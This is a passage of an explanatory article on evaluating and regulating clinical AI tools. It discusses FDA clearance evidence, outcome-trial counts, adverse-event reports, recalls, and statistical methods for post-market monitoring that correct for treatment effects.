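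When the trial has no data on some patients, the method gives only the best and worst possible results. If a lower threshold adds alerts for 50 patients in 1,000, anywhere from none to all of them might die, so the estimate covers a range of at least 50 deaths, compared with the two deaths the alert prevented in the example. The method is therefore much more useful for an update that withdraws some alerts than for one that adds many. It also assumes that patients and care have not changed since the trial, but such changes are often the reason a model needs updating. Chen and Oberst support their proposal with proofs and a simulation, and have not yet tried it on an actual hospital trial.

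### Tools that recommend treatments

For a tool that chooses between blood pressure drugs A and B, the developer has to know which drug works better for which patients, and the hospital has to know whether patients do better when doctors see the recommendation. Shalit's goal is close to what the hospital needs to know. He wants a treatment rule that would benefit patients more than existing treatment policies if applied to everyone. A rule that recommends what doctors would have prescribed anyway would not meet that goal, even if it predicted blood pressure accurately.

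Records alone may not be enough to develop such a rule. If doctors never gave drug B to patients with kidney disease, the records contain no evidence about how those patients respond to it. Ordinary prediction can also mislead when a treatment changes other inputs. In an example from Feuerriegel and colleagues, a model predicts diabetes risk from smoking and body mass index. Changing only the smoking entry would give a wrong estimate of the benefit of quitting, because people's weight also changes when they quit.

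Chen and Oberst cite the INSPIRE trials as a positive example of testing recommendations directly. The tool in these trials predicted the likelihood of antibiotic resistance and recommended antibiotics accordingly. Chen and Oberst also list recent failed trials, including PROTEUS, which tested machine learning as an aid for reading heart ultrasounds taken under stress.

### What the FDA asks for

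The FDA clears most tools without a comparison of this kind. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined 691 devices that the agency had cleared by July 2023. Of these, 668 (97%) came through the 510(k) route, which does not require independent proof of benefit. The FDA's published summaries mentioned a randomized trial for six devices and patient outcomes for three. Nearly half of the summaries did not report any study design. In a 510(k) application, the manufacturer compares its device with an older one that may itself have had little clinical testing, so the new device can have the same gap in evidence.

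The FDA did once publish a more demanding description of what good evidence looks like. FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017), a guidance document on clinical evaluation that Stern and Price cited, adopted a three-part test from IMDRF:

- Valid clinical association: does the output correspond to the medical condition?
- Analytical validation: does the software process its input correctly and reliably?
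- Clinical validation: does using the output achieve the intended purpose in the target population, in the context of care?

A sepsis score could measure a real sign of sepsis and calculate it correctly, satisfying the first two parts, but fail the third because nobody acts on it. The guidance defined a clinically meaningful output by its positive impact on health, but it also allowed outcomes "related to the function" of the software, including diagnosis, so a manufacturer could argue that an accurate diagnosis was enough. Manufacturers could also rely on existing data, and for some low-risk software they could judge their own evidence without independent review.

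The FDA withdrew the guidance in January 2026 without giving a reason, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026). The agency loosened its policy on decision support software the same week. In *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* (2026), McCarty wrote that the withdrawal seemed to fit the agency's wider relaxation of digital health rules.

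The withdrawal changes very little for a manufacturer preparing an application. When the FDA issued the guidance, it wrote in the Federal Register (2017) that the document did not modify "current regulatory expectations, including those for regulatory submissions". The agency meant to use the guidance's principles when developing later rules. The guidance had never required outcome evidence, so withdrawing it did not end such a requirement. The withdrawal did remove a published standard that hospitals or critics could cite to the agency, and the FDA's stated starting point for stricter rules.

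### How many devices have outcome studies

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) published the most recent count in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They listed every AI device that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025, and linked 34 of the 1,357 (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Twelve had posted results, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and three (0.2% of all the devices) had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the 34 with trials.

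To find these studies, they searched PubMed automatically for the names of devices and manufacturers together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also used a program to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages and searched PubMed for papers that included those numbers.

This method could miss many studies. A trial that began after clearance would not normally appear in the summary, and a paper may describe a product by a research name that the company later dropped. Abulibdeh and colleagues could not open every summary in full, and they did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They counted only a trial's primary endpoint, so a trial that measured deaths as a secondary outcome would not qualify. They also overcounted prospective trials, since their own breakdown lists four of the 34 as retrospective.

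Lin and colleagues searched by hand, with up to three attempts per device, and found peer-reviewed research on 39% of their devices. They accepted any study of a device's performance, so their figure doesn't directly contradict the other team's result, but it shows how much the method matters. Both teams found three devices with patient outcomes, but this is probably a coincidence, because Lin and colleagues counted outcomes mentioned in the FDA summaries and included vital signs.

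The title's "3 actually tested" is therefore too definite, because three is only the number that this search found. But even if the search missed nine out of ten such studies, the true figure would be about 2% of devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of ordinary devices, so they cannot say whether AI devices are less likely to be tested this way.

### Should regulators require outcome evidence?

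Ayers and colleagues argued in 2024 for regulating health care AI by patient outcomes, and Joshi and colleagues made a fuller case the following year. They say a tool should be "actionable", meaning that it changes what someone does, and that the change should improve outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues would require such evidence, with prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and multicenter outcome trials of at least 2,000 patients afterward.

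Trials are expensive because they have to fit into clinical work at several hospitals with different record systems, and staff need training. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and add that investors reward clearance more than evidence of benefit. But trials that use routine records can be much cheaper, and a hospital system that already plans to introduce a tool in stages can randomize the order. Payers could also make reimbursement depend on the results, which would give companies a reason to pay for trials.

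Sample size is a harder problem. In a trial of the invented alert with 1,000 patients in each group, we would expect 24 deaths without the alert and 22 with it, but the trial could reliably detect only a fall to about eight. Even if all 100 deteriorating patients were treated, there would still be 20 deaths. A mandatory trial of 2,000 patients would almost certainly fail to show the benefit of an alert that works. It would make more sense to set the sample size for each tool and, where deaths are rare, to use outcomes such as days alive and out of hospital.

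Low-risk tools hardly need trials of patient outcomes. A program that stores blood pressure readings for later review should store them correctly, but a trial measuring its effect on mortality would add nothing useful. The withdrawn guidance already matched the level of scrutiny to the risk.

Diagnostic tools are harder to evaluate because many decisions lie between a scan and a patient's recovery. If a program finds the same strokes as a radiologist but sooner, and earlier trials have shown that faster treatment helps, evidence of accuracy and speed may be enough. The same evidence is weaker for a program that finds mild cases radiologists usually miss. The earlier trials may have included few such patients, so that program needs its own outcome study.

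## Monitoring tools after release, and how the article was received

Post-market monitoring means checking how a device performs after release. Once a hospital adopts a sepsis alert, someone has to watch the data going into it, the accuracy of its scores, differences between groups of patients, how staff respond, and whether patients do better. If the laboratory starts reporting a test in different units, the inputs change the same day, but prediction errors appear only after patients have recovered or deteriorated. A change in the death rate may take years to detect because deaths are rare.

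A tool can get worse without any change to its software. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, notes that sepsis tools became much less accurate in 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic changed who was in the hospital. He also cites Lyell and colleagues' analysis of safety reports to the FDA. Most reports described technical faults, but problems with how people used a device were four times as likely to harm patients.

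Hospitals often have no baseline for how a device should perform in subgroups of patients. A study that Price cites found that, of the 903 AI devices the FDA had authorized by August 2024, fewer than a third came with results by sex and fewer than a quarter with results by age.

### A useful alert can look like a failing one

Comparing an alert's predictions with what happened can make a useful alert look less accurate than it is, because acting on the alert changes what happens. The alert in the earlier example flags 170 of 1,000 patients, 80 of whom will deteriorate without treatment. If treatment prevents half of those deteriorations, only 40 flagged patients deteriorate, and the share of alerts that appear correct falls from 47% to 24%. The alert's sensitivity also seems to fall, from 80% to 67%, because the 20 patients it missed still deteriorate.

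A hospital that switched the alert off because of these figures would lose the benefit. Retraining the model on the new records could also do harm, because the retrained model would wrongly rate patients like the 40 who recovered as low risk, as the pneumonia model did with asthma patients.

Treatment can also hide a real decline in a tool's performance. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, consider a hypothetical tool that predicts whether a patient will suffer nausea or vomiting after surgery, with and without a preventive drug. They mainly want to track its negative predictive value, the share of patients labeled safe who stay well.

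As an invented example, suppose the tool labels 100 patients as safe without the drug, but 20 of them would be sick without it, so the label is correct for 80% of them. Fifty of the 100 have a history of motion sickness, and 15 of those 50 would be sick without the drug, compared with 5 of the other 50. The anesthetists give the drug to 40 of the patients with that history anyway. Of the 10 left untreated, 3 are sick, as are 5 of the 50 untreated patients without that history. The hospital sees 52 of 60 untreated patients stay well, or 87%, so the tool looks more accurate than it is.

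### Correcting for treatment

The hospital can correct the figure by weighting. Only one in five patients with motion sickness went without the drug, so it counts each of those 10 patients five times. They then represent 50 patients, of whom 15 would be sick. With the other 50 patients included, 80 out of 100 would be well, which is the true value.

This works only if the records include the anesthetists' reasons for choosing the drug, which is the unconfoundedness assumption again. It also requires positivity. If the anesthetists had treated all 50 patients with motion sickness, the hospital would have no untreated ones to weight. Feng and colleagues warn that this becomes more likely as a tool gets more accurate. After release, the hospital also needs time to learn how its clinicians prescribe before it can start monitoring.

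Alternatively, the hospital can assign the drug partly at random, so it knows each patient's chance of receiving the drug. The odds can still favor the treatment the tool recommends. Hospitals may accept this for nausea, which isn't life-threatening, but they could hardly withhold antibiotics at random from patients with suspected sepsis. They could instead hide a small random share of the sepsis alerts, although this becomes harder to justify once the alert has proved useful.

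Even an accurate tool will have runs of bad luck. To tell these from a real decline, Feng and colleagues use a control chart, a method from industrial quality control. In its simplest form, the chart tracks

C(t) = max over τ of Σ (c − rᵢ), summed from patient τ to patient t.

Here c is the lowest acceptable share of correct predictions, and rᵢ is 1 if the prediction for patient i was right and 0 if it was wrong. If c is 0.9, each right prediction lowers the sum by 0.1 and each wrong one raises it by 0.9. Because the chart uses whichever starting patient τ gives the largest sum, a long run of correct predictions cannot hide a recent run of errors. The hospital investigates when C(t) passes a preset limit. To correct for treatment, the hospital divides rᵢ by the patient's chance of getting the treatment in question, and sets rᵢ to 0 for patients who got the other one.

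Feng and colleagues tested several charts in a simulation in which the risk of nausea rose for 40% of patients partway through. The uncorrected chart did poorly. The charts that usually raised the alarm soonest checked whether the predicted risks were overconfident in any subgroup, rather than tracking average accuracy. Randomization sped up detection when the risk changed under the drug, but slowed it when the risk changed without the drug, because fewer patients went without the drug under randomization than under ordinary care.

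These results come from simulated data, and one of the two subgroups the charts tracked matched the affected patients exactly. A hospital would rarely know in advance which patients a tool would fail.

### Adverse event reports and recalls

The FDA relies on much simpler information, mainly from MAUDE, a database of adverse event reports on medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals have narrower reporting duties, and individual doctors and patients have none. These duties do not cover software that the law excludes from the definition of a device.

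Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports on AI devices that the FDA had cleared from 2010 to 2023. Stern is one of the five authors. They write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, and Price repeats the figure as "just five devices". But in their own breakdown by product type, the five largest types account for only 824 reports (87%).

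The reports are still highly concentrated. A system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor with a smartphone app account for 63% of them. These are not necessarily the worst products, because MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each device, and the two manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

Many reports also lack basic facts, and the gaps are larger for AI devices than for devices in general.

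| Information missing from reports | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Some entries are misleading. Both deaths in the sample involved users of the glucose monitor, but nothing in the reports indicated that the device had contributed. In another case, a heart analysis missed a patient's disease. The manufacturer reported an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

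The main problem is that an adverse event report describes one patient, and better paperwork would not change that. If a tool gives someone an 80% chance of having a disease and the person turns out to be healthy, the tool may have been right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong, but nobody could tell from a single case. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless rather than report it.

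Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on performance and on changes to the training data and the conditions of use. They also suggest labels like those on food, stating which patients' data the developer used for training and testing. Quarterly reports would be a clear improvement, but their accuracy figures would need to account for treatment prompted by the alerts. Otherwise, the most useful alerts could look the least accurate, because treatment prevented the outcomes they predicted.

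Recalls are another sign of trouble. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls among 950 AI devices. Of these recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Some devices were recalled several times, so the 182 recalls involved only 60 devices, and about 97% of the 950 had no recall in their first year.

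Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that requiring prospective tests could reduce the risk. This is plausible, but it treats an association as a cause, since companies that test their products may also be more careful in other ways.

A newer analysis, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives weaker support. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices it covered, and half of those recalls came within about 15 months of authorization. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one, but the evidence for a difference was much less clear after adjustment for other factors. Products that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for stand-alone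 software, so many of these recalls may have had little to do with a machine learning model.

Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for earlier signs of trouble. They found no matching entry in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They matched entries by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some, but this is still a poor result for a system meant to give warning.

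### The FDA's plans

Since the 2019 proposal, the FDA has turned its idea of approving changes in advance into predetermined change control plans. Price describes an example from the FDA's guidance in which the maker of a program that helps clinicians assess skin lesions could use its plan to add support for new smartphone cameras after testing them, but not to sell a version directly to patients. By early 2026, the agency had not authorized any tool that retrains itself automatically.

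Without a plan, a manufacturer typically seeks a new 510(k) clearance for a significant update by comparing it with the previous version. Small differences can add up, because version C may be equivalent to B, and B to A, even though C is not equivalent to A. A plan that sets the tests in advance can limit this if they are the right tests. If a plan required the maker of a sepsis alert to retrain it whenever the share of correct alerts fell, a successful alert would trigger its own retraining, because preventing sepsis would make correct alerts look false.

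In September 2025, the FDA requested comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked how to detect drift, how to combine human and automated checks, how clinical outcomes and user feedback should shape updates, and what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices*.

In August 2026 the FDA asked further questions about generative AI, which composes new text or images and may answer the same question differently each time, in a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper sets no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Its ideas for monitoring include repeating benchmark tests periodically and having clinicians review samples of output, according to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving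 Target* (2026). Manufacturers might also have to monitor the general-purpose "foundation model" underlying their product, which another company may control, as Katten notes in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, doubts that it will, because the agency has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The trade would also be risky while monitoring depends so heavily on MAUDE. Clinicians who review samples could catch a dangerous answer, but they could not tell from the samples alone whether patients were doing better.

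RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that more than 500 comments came in. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asks in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) for controls that rise gradually with risk and for evaluation standards that the FDA develops with industry and standards bodies. Provider groups are more concerned with who bears responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that they want the FDA to hold technology companies accountable for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools.

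The providers have a point about expertise, but a developer cannot monitor a tool alone. The hospital holds the records of who received treatment and what happened next, and the corrections that Feng and colleagues describe require those records. According to MedTech Dive, no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so the question is still largely hypothetical for that technology.

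### Sharing what works

Price thinks monitoring only for failures would waste an opportunity. If a hospital finds that a tool works especially well for some group of patients, or that a change in nurses' routines makes an alert more useful, other hospitals should hear about it. His model is the learning health system, in which hospitals continuously collect data on care, analyze it and change their practice accordingly. Changing practice is usually the hardest step, and Price expects AI to make it easier because updating software can be quicker than retraining staff.

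Epic already runs something like this, called Cosmos, which pools patient records from participating health systems and shows a clinician the predicted outcomes for similar patients. Only Epic customers who share their own data can use it, and Price does not want one company to be the main beneficiary of this kind of learning.

Price would require companies and health systems to share what works. He doubts that the usual objection, that nobody will pay to discover something competitors can copy for free, applies here, because hospitals mostly look for better ways of working to solve their own problems, and fitting a tool into a ward costs relatively little. He cites an estimate that validating a kidney tool and building it into local care costs $90,000, while developing it from scratch costs more than $215,000. The $90,000 is little by the standards of biomedical innovation, but it may be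 a lot for a small rural hospital.

Insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring, so Price suggests adding the new information to whatever systems the FDA requires for safety. Adding numbers such as accuracy by subgroup would take little work, but accounts of how a ward reorganized its work would take more, because someone has to write them. He also suggests that Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurance programs, make reporting a condition of payment for using AI.

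Stern and Price found in 2019 that hospitals lacked a reason to validate tools. Payment could give them one, but it would not make their reports reliable. A hospital that changes its routines and then sees fewer deaths has only a before-and-after comparison, and hospitals with disappointing results may be slower to report them. Price comes closest to an answer when he suggests that centrally managed health systems in other countries could run continuing trials of different ways to use a tool. American hospital systems could do the same across their wards.

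### Reception and influence

Stern and Price's article seems to have drawn little published response and no rebuttal. The clearest citation is in Price's own 2026 article, which cites it for the claim that FDA standards can influence practice with tools the agency doesn't oversee. That citation repeats the article's prediction without adding evidence for it. Stern's paper with Babic and colleagues, which is also about how the FDA should oversee machine learning, does not cite the article.

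Research at the FDA has moved in the direction Stern and Price wanted, whether or not they influenced it. Five of the ten people who wrote the 2023 monitoring paper worked at the agency's device center, including Subbaswamy, who had co-written the commentary on dataset shift. The paper uses causal inference to evaluate clinical tools, but it carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the FDA's. As research, it does not bind manufacturers.

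For the claim about influence, Price also cites another of his own papers, *An Incidental Standard for Medical AI* (2026), which describes a more specific way that it could happen. The paper examines the FDA's guidance on which decision support software is not a device. In explaining which software it will not regulate, the FDA describes in some detail how clinicians and software should work together, and Price argues that this description has become a powerful "quasi-standard".

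This is a good reason to think that the FDA can affect products it does not regulate, but it only weakly supports the 2019 prediction. Staying exempt gives a company an obvious reason to follow the guidance, but not to adopt causal validation, because exempt products do not have to meet the FDA's standards of evidence. The standard in Price's example also concerns how people use software, so a tool could meet it while relying on the chaplain's visits.

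The guidance has also changed since the FDA issued a draft in 2019. The final version in 2022 was significantly different, and a revision in January 2026 loosened the policy. As more software becomes exempt, more of it depends on the voluntary influence that Stern and Price hoped for.

The federal health department's office for health information technology required vendors of AI in certified electronic health records to disclose information about its training and performance. This rule can cover decision support that the FDA does not regulate, and it does not depend on companies voluntarily adopting standards. But in December 2025 the Trump administration proposed to roll back some of the requirements, according to Price.

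In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to use the authority it had long claimed over laboratory-developed tests. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, holding that the law did not give the agency this power. The FDA then restored the earlier wording of its regulations.

The ruling probably matters little for TREWS or Sepsis Watch, because the label never fit them well. Their status is more likely to depend on the general definition of a device and the exemption for decision support. Sepsis Watch might have trouble qualifying for the exemption, because it is a neural network and clinicians cannot easily review the basis for its predictions.
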